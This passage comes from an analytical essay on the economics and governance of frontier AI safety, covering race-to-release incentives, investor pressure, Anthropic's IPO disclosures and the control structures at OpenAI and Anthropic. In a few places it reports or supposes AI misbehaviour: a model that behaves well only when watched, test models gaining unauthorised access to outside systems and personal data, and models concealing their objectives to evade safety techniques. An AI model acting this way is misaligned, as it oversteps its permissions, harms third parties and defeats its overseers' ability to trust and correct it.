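What they actually do depends on the reward for being first. Assume a 33% chance that both systems are safe, and that both periods count equally:

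- If the first firm would keep 90% of the market, going first is worth an extra $13.2 million in the second period. That exceeds the expected loss, so both firms release at once, whatever they expect of each other.
- If it would keep 70%, going first is worth $6.6 million. A firm would not release alone. But if both release, they split the market and each expects to lose only $5 million in the first period, so each will release if it expects the other to.
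- If it would keep 60%, going first is worth $3.3 million, and both firms wait.

Choi and colleagues attribute the middle case to fear of missing out. This fear makes hasty releases possible under a much wider range of conditions, and both firms would be better off if they trusted each other to wait.

When the firms' systems are very similar and their tests are weak, the opposite problem arises, and each firm waits to learn from its rival's release. The extra waiting may hurt the firms but benefit everyone else. Choi and colleagues find that if a catastrophe would harm society enough and the two periods matter about equally, society does best when neither firm releases early.

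In one model of AI release, a firm without rivals releases its system at the best time for society if its share of the harm equals its share of the benefit. If it keeps a third of the benefit as profit and customers enjoy the rest, it should bear a third of the harm. Making it pay for all the harm would make it too cautious, because it would weigh all the harm against only a third of the benefit. With two firms, getting this share right is not enough, because each still gains by releasing first.

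The model's main weakness when applied to long-term safety is its assumption that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further damage. That assumption is reasonable for a faulty chatbot, but not for a system that has escaped its operators' control.

### What buyers can see, and who gets hurt

Whether a safety measure pays for itself depends largely on whether buyers can see that it works and whether they would suffer without it. The table applies these two tests to five kinds of measure.

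| Measure | Can a buyer see the benefit? | Who suffers without it? | Commercial support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Yes, in daily use | Mostly the buyer | Strong |
| Refusal of misuse | Partly: buyers notice refusals but not the attacks they prevent | The buyer if its own chatbot misbehaves, strangers if a user plans an attack | Mixed |
| Security of model weights | Hardly | The developer, and the public if thieves misuse the model | Some, because the developer is protecting its own property |
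| Research on loss of control | Rarely | Potentially everyone | Weak, unless it also improves the product |
| Delay | No, buyers see only that the product is missing | Depends on the flaws that testing would have found | Usually negative |

The market pays for some protection against misuse because one safeguard can protect both customers and strangers. According to Kahn, many business customers thought Claude was harder to trick into revealing company secrets, producing hate speech or explaining how to make a biological weapon. The first two failures would hurt or embarrass the customer, while the third would endanger strangers. Anthropic uses separate AI models to check users' requests and Claude's answers for such attempts. If the same screening system can stop all three, businesses that want to protect their secrets also help pay for protection against weapons. But a filter that only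 blocks dangerous biology doesn't benefit most customers, and it occasionally flags harmless requests.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's monitoring, and can try to train away its refusals. A developer has a strong reason to prevent theft, since the weights are among its most valuable assets. It has less reason to spend more on security than the weights are worth to it, even if a theft would do far greater harm to the public. A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download has no commercial reason to guard them.

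Research on loss of control can overlap with product development. Kahn notes that businesses also want models to follow human intentions and want to understand why models produce particular answers. The overlap ends where customers cannot judge the result. A model that behaved well only when it expected someone to check its work could pass every test a customer was likely to run. A developer that fixed this problem would have a safer model, but its customers might not notice the difference.

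Delaying a release has the least market support. Customers may be glad afterwards that a developer found a serious flaw before release, but they cannot easily tell a well-tested product from one that is simply late.

### What airlines and cars suggest

Market incentives for safety should work well in aviation, because customers share the risk and crashes make the news. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, explains that passengers can punish a careless airline by paying only lower fares, employees by demanding higher wages, and insurers by charging higher premiums. They can do this properly only if they know how careful the airline is, and the airline usually knows more about that than they do.

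In *Fear of Flying?*, Rose (1991) compared the accident records of 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their profit margins in the previous year. Using the earlier margin reduced the risk that any link would simply reflect accidents lowering profits. A margin five percentage points higher was associated with about 5% fewer accidents and over 15% fewer fatal ones. The link was strongest among the small and medium-sized airlines in the group and may not have existed among the largest. Rose suggested that this might be because the public knew more about the largest airlines' safety, because these airlines could raise money more easily, or because regulators watched them more closely. Frontier AI developers resemble the largest airlines in their ability to raise money, but outsiders know much less about how safe their systems are.

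Thin margins may also affect safety in ways other than a shortage of money. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University found that an airline's accident risk was highest when it was very close to its financial target and fell as it moved further above or below it, according to BYU. This may be because managers cut corners when a small saving would let them reach the target. If so, a profitable company could still take risks to meet a forecast.

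Stronger price competition did not make US airlines more dangerous overall. After the government deregulated the industry in 1978, passengers' risk of death fell from 1 in 2.5 million domestic jet flights in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86, according to figures Rose cites. Accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71%, more than accidents as a whole, which suggests that airlines did not skimp on maintenance. The risk on new airlines was much higher, at 1 in 870,000, but that figure is based on only three fatal accidents.

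These results are only partly evidence about the market, because deregulation let airlines set their own fares and routes but left federal safety rules in force. An airline could not legally cut fares by ignoring those rules. Frontier AI developers compete without comparably extensive safety rules, so the aviation record is less reassuring for AI than it first appears.

Airlines also share safety information. The University of North Dakota (UND 2025) describes a system in which anyone working in US aviation can report a problem anonymously and without punishment, and analysts search the combined reports for warning signs. A passenger's risk of dying on a US airline is now below 1 in 98 million. Sharing makes commercial sense if a crash at one airline frightens passengers away from others.

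The same fear discourages airlines from advertising their safety. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) describes research by the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s airlines followed unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, open water or maintenance work in their advertisements. Pan Am broke with this tradition in the 1980s by promoting its security, and in 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie, killing 270 people.

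Gioino argues that Anthropic risks a similar mistake. Its warnings may impress engineers, investors and business buyers, but the general public may conclude that all AI is dangerous, including Anthropic's. If Gioino is right, a developer can profit from a reputation for safety among specialists and still find it hard to sell safety to the general public.

Car buyers' choices show that customers may not pay for safety even when they are the ones at risk. When Ford offered seat belts as a $27 extra in the 1950s, only about 2% of its buyers took them. Regulators later made belts compulsory, but most Americans still took decades to start wearing them. Today, some manufacturers advertise safety and charge more for it, helped by crash-test ratings that let buyers compare cars. Better information about AI systems could similarly increase demand for safety.

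But a car buyer has more reason to pay for an airbag than for a bonnet that is less likely to kill a pedestrian. Most people at risk from an AI catastrophe are in the pedestrian's position, because they had no part in the purchase. Safety ratings would help them only if buyers cared about strangers or some other pressure led developers to protect them.

### Can developers pull one another upwards?

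Amodei believes that developers face pressure to copy one another's safety practices to win staff, customers or public trust, and he calls this a race to the top. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes several ways this can happen. Rivals can adopt safety techniques that one company publishes. Responsible practices attract talented people, so other companies adopt similar practices. Published risk analyses also help the public oversee the industry.

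Recruitment is the most distinctive part of the argument. Many people joined Anthropic because of a particular practice, according to Amodei, who asks them when they accept to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Amodei says that after a few people do this, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media, Amodei says, and people underestimate these effects because they are decentralised and often implicit.

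Competition for researchers could encourage the safety measures that customers neglect. A bank buying an AI product cannot easily judge the developer's research on loss of control, but an experienced AI researcher can, and may care about people who will never use the product. If a rival must match Anthropic's practices to hire that researcher, the labour market gives it an incentive to adopt safety measures that the product market does not reward.

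There is little evidence for it, however, beyond Amodei's own account, and he has an obvious interest in believing that Anthropic improves the industry. A company can also become "more interested" in a practice without adopting it, or adopt a version that looks good to candidates but changes little. The pressure also depends on researchers being scarce and caring about safety. If AI systems take over more of the research, developers will need fewer recruits and can more easily ignore what those recruits want.

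Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are all safety frameworks, meaning published policies that state which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Their similarity does not settle whether Amodei's view is right. Dubach (2026) points out in *Two Anthropics* that companies under similar regulatory pressure may have developed the common features independently. Better evidence for Amodei's view would be a practice that no regulator was asking for and that rivals adopted soon after losing job candidates over it.

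Dubach proposes another test, comparing how fast safety practices and new capabilities spread between companies. In 2026, Dubach judged that capabilities were spreading faster. Even if that is right, Anthropic's example may have had an effect, since rivals might have adopted fewer safety practices without it. But the comparison matters because, as Amodei acknowledges, a leading company can do more to improve others' practices, while its lead also speeds up the whole field, and this could leave less time to use those practices.

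Amodei accepts that commercial pressure towards a race to the bottom is "very real" and presents the race to the top as a way to counteract it. The race to the top is likely to work best for measures that are cheap to copy. It does not win back the customers a company loses by waiting. In the same essay, Amodei asks for legislation to slow frontier AI development.

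## How do investors affect what a developer can afford to hold back?

A developer that loses customers by waiting can keep operating on its investors' money as long as they keep supplying it. How long that works depends on how much the developer has promised to spend and what its investors want in return. Both are unusually easy to see at Anthropic, which had to publish its finances before it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

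### Who supplies the money

According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the listing and still held $131 billion. Its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the general public, then brought in $93.5 billion at $83 a share, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders (Anthropic, 2026). Seven business partners bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price. The IPO broke the record of $75 billion set by SpaceX in June, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026).

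Xinhua also reported that Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about three times its revenue. That figure makes the company look far shorter of cash than it was. Mowshowitz attributes the $80 billion loss in the first half of the year to notes that convert into shares. As the shares rose in value, so did the notes, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss. Its cash flow over the same six months was positive, at $3.9 billion.

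Most of the need for money is still to come. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments for computing alone at $750 billion. Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand.

Fixed payments make holding back a model more expensive. Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $110 billion and costs of $100 billion. If a delay cuts revenue by 5% and costs fall in proportion, profit falls from $10 billion to $9.5 billion. If the costs are fixed, profit falls to $4.5 billion. When a developer signs data-centre contracts, it is therefore partly deciding how long it can afford to hold back a future model.

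By a rough estimate, Anthropic could probably afford a delay of six weeks, but not a long halt that sent customers to rivals. The listing brought its cash to about $249 billion before fees. If quarterly revenue stayed at the $17 billion it reached in the third quarter of 2026, the company would collect another $289 billion by the end of 2030, for a total of $538 billion. About half of the $895 billion it plans to spend falls due by then. Anthropic could pay that without growing, but it would have only about $90 billion left for salaries and everything else over those four years, and would still have the other half to pay.

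Shareholders who dislike a delay can sell their shares, which lowers the price at which the company can sell new ones, but they cannot demand their money back. Lenders and the owners of leased equipment have stronger rights. Mills reports a warning in the prospectus that if Anthropic fails to meet some obligations, it could default on others, might have to repay debts early, and could lose access to computing. A lender has little reason to care whether a missed payment came from bad management or from a decision to test a model for longer.

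The seven partners, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, have different interests from the other investors. They make chips or memory, or rent out computing power, so they profit when Anthropic spends. Suppose a chipmaker owns $4 billion of Anthropic's shares and earns $2 billion a year from selling it chips. A slowdown that raised the share price by 5% would add $200 million to the value of those shares, but if it also cut the chip earnings by a fifth, the chipmaker would lose $400 million a year. It could reasonably oppose a slowdown that other shareholders welcomed.

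No single supplier seems able to dictate Anthropic's pace, though. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* noted that the company had deliberately spread its computing across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. In *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*, the news outlet SAN expected a listing to further reduce the company's reliance on large technology companies but add pressure from shareholders.

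### Do only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier?

According to a familiar argument, charters and good intentions make little difference in the end, because investors' choices determine which developers stay at the frontier. Training now costs more than founders or donors can pay, so developers need investors who expect a return. Those investors put the most money into the companies that promise the highest profits. A developer that gives up profit for safety raises less, trains a weaker model and has even less to offer investors the next time. After a few rounds, the only companies left at the frontier are those that acted to maximise profit, whatever their founders believed and even if nobody involved was especially greedy.

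How fast a cautious developer falls behind depends on how much profit it gives up. Suppose its budget grows 3.2-fold a year while rivals' budgets grow 3.5-fold, in line with the recent growth in training costs. After five years, it would have 64% as much to spend as each rival, putting it a little over four months behind. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei regards US frontier companies as rarely more than a few months apart, so the cautious developer might still be competitive. If its budget grew only 2.5-fold a year, it would be 16 months behind and probably no longer competitive. The argument is therefore much more convincing for large, lasting sacrifices of profit than for small ones.

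Founders' voting control can limit investors' influence over when a developer releases its work. Anthropic says its co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, so outside shareholders cannot vote through a faster release schedule. But voting control protects founders only from existing shareholders. A company that needs hundreds of billions of dollars more must still persuade new investors and lenders, who can decline to fund it.

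Investors have also been more patient than the argument predicts. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos in April 2026, it was valued at around $380 billion, as Nolan reported at the time. Seven weeks later, it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that, before its listing, the company warned that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and hold back revenue. Investors still paid $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 range it had marketed.

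However, they may have been paying for what Mythos could do. Having a model too dangerous to release shows that a developer is ahead, which it could not show if it had never trained the model. Investors may also have expected the restraint to stay cheap. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's prospectus played down its willingness to bear real costs for safety, and reads the document as ruling out most kinds of pacing (deliberately slowing capability growth) unless the whole industry joins in.

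Investors also fund developers that don't slow down. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that Z.AI, a leading Chinese developer, raised another $5 billion on the September weekend when American chief executives were calling for a slowdown. Alphabet and Meta depend less on new investors than Anthropic does because advertising pays for much of their spending. They are therefore freer to wait, but also to carry on when a rival runs short of money.

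### How share prices moved when developers talked of slowing down

Amodei made that September call on Saturday 12th, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and other AI leaders quickly backed it. Roytburg reported that by Monday morning the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chipmakers, was down almost 6% and Nvidia was down more than 3%. Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, but Amazon was down 1.6%. The Nasdaq, an index weighted towards technology companies, fell 1%, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026).

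Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, explained the split by who pays for data centres and who gets paid for them. If AI progress slowed, the big cloud companies could stop building and keep earning from what they already had. Suppose one of them takes in $200 billion a year before construction costs and spends $150 billion of it on data centres, leaving $50 billion. If it halved that spending, it would have $125 billion left, and its suppliers would lose $75 billion in orders.

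Dan Ives, another technology analyst, doubted that spending was in danger. He expected Meta and other developers to use the time to catch up if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. Luria's explanation implies that Meta's shareholders gain if every developer slows down, including Meta, while Ives's implies that they gain if only its rivals do. A rise in Meta's shares fits both explanations, so the price alone cannot show which kind of slowdown shareholders want.

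It cannot even show that the slowdown was the cause. Luria thought the slowdown was not yet real, because no laboratory had announced a halt to training. On the same morning, oil was above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5%, and investors increasingly expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. Higher rates make borrowing for data centres more expensive, which would hurt chipmakers even without any talk of safety. Higher rates do not so easily explain why Alphabet and Microsoft rose, so talk of a slowdown probably played some part.

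Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. They opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data.) Shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026).

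At the first day's closing value, 7% of Anthropic is worth about $120 billion, while six weeks of revenue at the third quarter's rate is less than $8 billion, so buyers that morning must have been thinking about more than six weeks of sales. They may have taken the delay as a sign that Anthropic was comfortably ahead, or hoped that the legislation Amodei proposed in the same essay would restrain its rivals. Nolan also mentions unconfirmed rumours from the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, which gave anyone who believed them a reason to buy that was unrelated to the delay.

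Investors may already have known about the delay. Anthropic had disclosed in its prospectus that it put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to strengthen its defences against theft of the model's weights. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) covered that disclosure on 26 October. If the two delays are the same, the news had been public for five weeks. An opening price is also a poor guide to what investors conclude after some thought. Anthropic's shares fell 13% between the first trade and the close on their first day.

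Economists try to get around such problems with event studies. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market, subtract that from its movement on the day of an announcement, and average the remainder across many similar announcements. Suppose a developer's shares typically move by 4% a day for unrelated reasons. With *n* announcements, the typical error in the average is 4% divided by the square root of *n*. To distinguish a true effect of 1% from chance, researchers would want an error of at most 0.5%, which requires 64 announcements. Anthropic had made one, after less than two weeks of trading. The safest conclusion from 30 November is that a developer can announce a six-week delay without its share price collapsing.

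### Why share prices barely register extinction

Suppose investors agreed with Amodei, who has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. It might seem that they should pay up to a quarter less for an AI company's shares. But extinction would make every other asset worthless too. If *q* is the chance of extinction and *V* is what an asset will be worth if humanity survives, its expected value is

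(1 − *q*) × *V*.

Say a share will be worth $200 if humanity survives, and a bond will be worth $100. If *q*, the probability of extinction, is 25%, their expected values are $150 and $75. The share is worth two bonds, as it would be with no risk. An investor choosing between them can ignore extinction, since nobody would be around to collect on either. Moving the money into a bank account would not help, for the same reason.

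An investor who sells shares to make extinction less likely hardly changes the odds. Suppose the chance of extinction would fall by one percentage point if all of Anthropic's shareholders withdrew their money. Someone with a millionth of the shares, worth $1.75 million, could then reduce that chance by at most one in 100 million by selling. If that investor valued their own life at $10 million, the reduction would be worth 10 cents to them. If the shares were likely to earn 1% more than the alternative, selling would cost them $17,500. The effect on the risk would usually be even smaller, because somebody else buys the shares.

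A very large fund has more reason to press developers on safety. Under the same assumptions, if it owned 5% of the company and $10 trillion of other assets, the withdrawal would be worth $5 billion to its clients in protected savings alone, compared with $875 million in lost returns. However, a fund manager whose clients compare annual returns with those of other funds gets little credit for preventing a disaster.

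Share prices should respond much better to the risk of an accident that would ruin one developer but leave the rest of the world intact. Investors can avoid that loss by owning something else, so a developer that looks accident-prone should find it harder to raise money. But once an accident is bad enough to bankrupt the company, its shareholders lose the same amount whether the harm is $2 trillion or $20 trillion. Pressure from investors therefore stops increasing at about the point where accidents become severe enough for long-term safety to be the main concern.

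### What interest rates might add

The risk of extinction affects whether saving is worthwhile, but not which asset is best to hold. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that people who expected extinction would spend more now and save less. People who expected AI to make them much richer would do the same, because an extra dollar would mean less to them later. Borrowers would then have to offer higher interest to attract savings, so the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) should rise whether investors expect AI to go very well or very badly.

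A standard formula for the real rate *r* is roughly

*r* = *ρ* + *θ* × *g* + *δ*,

where *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, *θ* is how strongly people prefer to keep their consumption even over time, and *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction. With *ρ* at 1%, *θ* at 1 and *g* at 2%, the real rate is 3%. If people came to expect 8% growth, it would rise to 9%. If they instead expected a 2% yearly chance of extinction, which adds up to about 45% over 30 years, it would rise to 5%.

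When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in 2023, long-term real interest rates were far too low to fit either expectation. They concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, safe or unsafe, in the coming decades. They supported their argument by showing that real rates tend to be higher in countries where people expect faster growth.

Investors would struggle to profit from correcting the market. A bond that pays out in 30 years loses 58% of its price if its interest rate rises from 2% to 5%, so an investor who expects catastrophe could bet against such bonds. But the bet pays only if other investors change their minds early enough for the winner to spend the money. Someone who expects them to stay calm until the catastrophe has no reason to bet, so interest rates could stay low even if many well-informed people were worried. This problem weakens the argument from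 low rates more for extinction than for rapid growth, because a person who correctly predicts growth will still be alive to use the profit.

AI could also push interest rates down. People who fear losing their jobs to it may save more, and if most of the gains go to a few owners, average growth is a poor guide to how much ordinary savers expect their own incomes to grow.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks, for government, inflation-protected and corporate bonds alike. Yields should have risen if each release had convinced investors that transformative AI was closer. In their simple model, the fall means that investors lowered their growth forecasts or came to think extreme outcomes, whether extinction or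 vast abundance, were less likely. Alternatively, investors may have hoped for more from the new models than they got.

The study is evidence against the view that investors were preparing for transformation in those years. It is weak evidence about how dangerous AI was, because bond traders may have been wrong. High rates now would not prove that they had changed their minds, either. The 5% yield in September 2026 included compensation for inflation, which oil prices were pushing up. Developers and cloud companies are also borrowing heavily to build data centres, which can raise rates even if lenders expect only a profitable industry.

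### Does it help to warn investors?

Companies that sell shares to the public must tell buyers what could go wrong. By Mills's count, Anthropic's list of risks ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's when it went public. Anthropic's list included facts that outsiders could hardly have discovered. During cybersecurity tests, four of the company's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

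The technology site The State of AI argues that a prospectus changes the nature of such warnings. For years, Anthropic had little to lose by talking about existential risk, and doing so helped it stand out as the careful developer. In a prospectus, the company makes the same statements under legal liability, to people deciding whether to buy its stock. That is a good reason to take them more seriously than a speech or a blog post, though not every item deserves equal weight, because a company that has listed a danger is harder to sue for hiding it, which gives its lawyers a strong incentive to be thorough.

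Buyers paid above the marketed range despite the warnings, and pushed the price up a further 17% on the first day. This is to be expected, because an investor can believe the warnings of catastrophe and still find the shares a good buy. A more vivid description of the danger would therefore probably have made no difference. Mowshowitz found the description muted, with extinction mentioned only briefly and most alignment failures treated as ordinary technical problems.

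In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing is written for the wrong audience and includes little about the risks to everyone else. Chakravorti proposes a second kind of prospectus for AI to cover those risks, alongside the investor prospectus that came out of the railway manias. A prospectus protects investors because they can refuse to buy. People who might suffer from an AI accident have no such choice, so a public version would protect them only if someone could act on it for them, such as a regulator with the power to stop a release or an insurer that could raise its price. In terms of the earlier inequality, disclosure raises the developer's share of the harm only when a reader can make the developer pay.

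Even a well-placed reader would depend on what the developer knows. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic also said that its ability to measure how well aligned its models are "may decline as a result". If it does decline, later filings could be just as honest but contain less information about the risk that matters most.

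## Can a company's legal structure protect safety from its shareholders?

Anthropic's founders can outvote shareholders who want faster releases. But a shareholder who loses a vote can still sue if the directors have failed in their legal duties, which depend on the kind of company.

### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors of an ordinary company in Delaware, where both OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, must put stockholders first. Fried and Reiter (2026) note in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that managers can still get away with giving up profit for the public good if the sacrifice is modest, subtle or occasional.

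Safety often serves stockholders anyway. In slides for a class on AI and corporate law, Gadinis (2026) explains that Delaware boards must monitor "mission-critical" risks to their company, and that they breach their duty of loyalty if they don't try. If a court found a product's design unreasonably dangerous, the product's safety would become mission-critical. But this duty exists to protect the company, so it does little to prevent harm that the company will never have to pay for.

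Directors of an ordinary company would struggle to defend buying the $50 million safety measure from the worked example, because it saves the company only $10 million. Directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh stockholders' returns against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose, so they could buy the measure openly for the sake of the people it protects.

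They could also refuse to buy it. Delaware law does not specify how to weigh the three interests, and Fried and Reiter know of no court decision that does. They read the law as letting directors give profit a weight of a third, or only a fifth. Presumably directors could also give it much more.

A lawsuit claiming that the directors struck the wrong balance has little chance of succeeding. A decision stands if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in it and chose something that a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, not people who might be harmed in an accident, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The law therefore relies on stockholders to enforce the public purpose, even though they bear its cost and most of them bought their shares to make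 money.

Anthropic saw this weakness early. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the legal form lets directors balance public interests against profit, but does not make them accountable to the public or give them a reason to strike the balance well.

### How OpenAI's nonprofit kept control

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so it had no shareholders. In 2019 it put its business into a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their profits. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary, and their duty was to the mission of developing safe AGI that benefits all of humanity. They had no legal duty to avoid harming investors while pursuing that mission.

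On 17 November 2023, the directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which held 49% of the subsidiary, learned of it minutes beforehand. When an executive argued that the board could not have a duty to let the company die, one director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. About 700 of the 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. On 22 November the board announced Altman's return, and all but one of its members stepped down.

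*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review later attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety. Fried and Reiter think safety was at least part of the reason. Either way, the board had the legal power to dismiss him but lost the dispute within a week, because the staff could take most of the company's value with them if they left.

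A year later, OpenAI proposed to remove the profit cap and reduce the nonprofit to an ordinary shareholder. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, had made new funding conditional on removing the cap. But the plan needed approval from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee the nonprofit. After talks with them, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation in October 2025.

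The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company but appoints every director. Microsoft owns 27%, and other investors and staff own 47%. Holders of two thirds of the shares not owned by the Foundation can remove up to a third of the board in any year, but the Foundation chooses the replacements. The Foundation can also veto changes to the company's public purpose and some major transactions.

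The attorneys general set further conditions:

- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and must ignore stockholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair must not sit on the company's board.
- Most of the company's directors must be independent of its management.

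If OpenAI breaks these conditions, the attorneys general can intervene. Public benefit corporations do not normally have an outside enforcer like this. Anthropic has never been a charity and made no such agreement.

These powers depend on people being willing to use them. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone acting in that role, decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee would have to overrule the head of the company. When the new structure began, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, but that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Foundation also has money at stake, since it loses $26 billion that it could have given away for every $100 billion fall in OpenAI's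 value.

OpenAI has taken steps to limit the overlap between the two boards. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. The safety researcher Paul Christiano joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, sued over the company's move away from its nonprofit origins. A federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026, according to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a stock-market listing in June, but Altman said in September that the company had delayed the listing, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Jesse Fried told Gioino that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if the structure made it hard to list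 at a reasonable price. Any such request would be a good test of how firm the conditions are, but the delay postpones it.

### How Anthropic divides power

Anthropic chose its structure, whereas OpenAI's grew out of its nonprofit past. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed to have five trustees who elect their successors. Anthropic (2026) says the trustees hold no shares and are independent of management and investors. In July, it announced that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had joined them. The trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

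The company has five classes of common stock but sold only one to the public, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, points out. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes them as follows:

| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One vote per share on general matters | Yes |
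| N | Business partners | Almost none | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | The seven founders, jointly | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few limited matters | No |

The trust appoints four of the board's seven directors, and the founders effectively choose the other three. For one of the trust's four seats, however, the board's nominating committee can refuse a new appointee, or a removal that doesn't allege misconduct, and put the question to a staff vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by TechCrunch. The committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust can therefore count on choosing only three directors,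 the same number as the founders, and the staff may decide who becomes the seventh.

### Who could stop a release?

Suppose Anthropic has finished a powerful model. Its safety researchers want three more months of testing, but the chief executive wants to release it now.

The chief executive would probably decide unless the board stepped in. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring management to defer to the board on such a question. But the board oversees management, so a majority of directors could presumably order the delay. If the trust's four directors voted together, they would win four to three.

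They could do so only if all four seats were filled. In late October 2026 one was empty, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three others. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the chief executive broke ties under the charter in force shortly before the listing. If that rule still applies, one empty seat would be enough to let the release go ahead.

The trust could not order a delay itself, because the prospectus denies it any authority over strategy or day-to-day management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The trust could fill the empty seat or replace one of its directors who had voted for release. If that director held the special seat, the nominating committee could put the matter to a staff vote, but the model might already be on sale by the time the staff had voted.

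The founders can also take the more drastic step of dissolving the trust. NPR reports that this requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights. Any one founder can therefore block the dissolution. But if the founders' own 50.1% counts towards the majority, the seven together could dissolve the trust without anyone else's vote.

The result is very different if the chief executive wants the delay and shareholders object. As long as the founders agree, outside shareholders cannot elect any director the founders oppose or dissolve the trust without the founders. They could sue, but would have to show that no sensible person would have approved the delay. Outside shareholders would have more influence if the founders disagreed, because when most founders cannot agree on how to vote, the founders' 50.1% follows the votes of the Class A shareholders.

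Anthropic's structure therefore protects a cautious chief executive from shareholders much better than it protects the public from a hasty one. That may change over time. Once enough founders leave, their special share disappears and directors begin serving staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for an outsider to take over the board quickly. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on, but sees it as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

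### Can a safety board have too much power?

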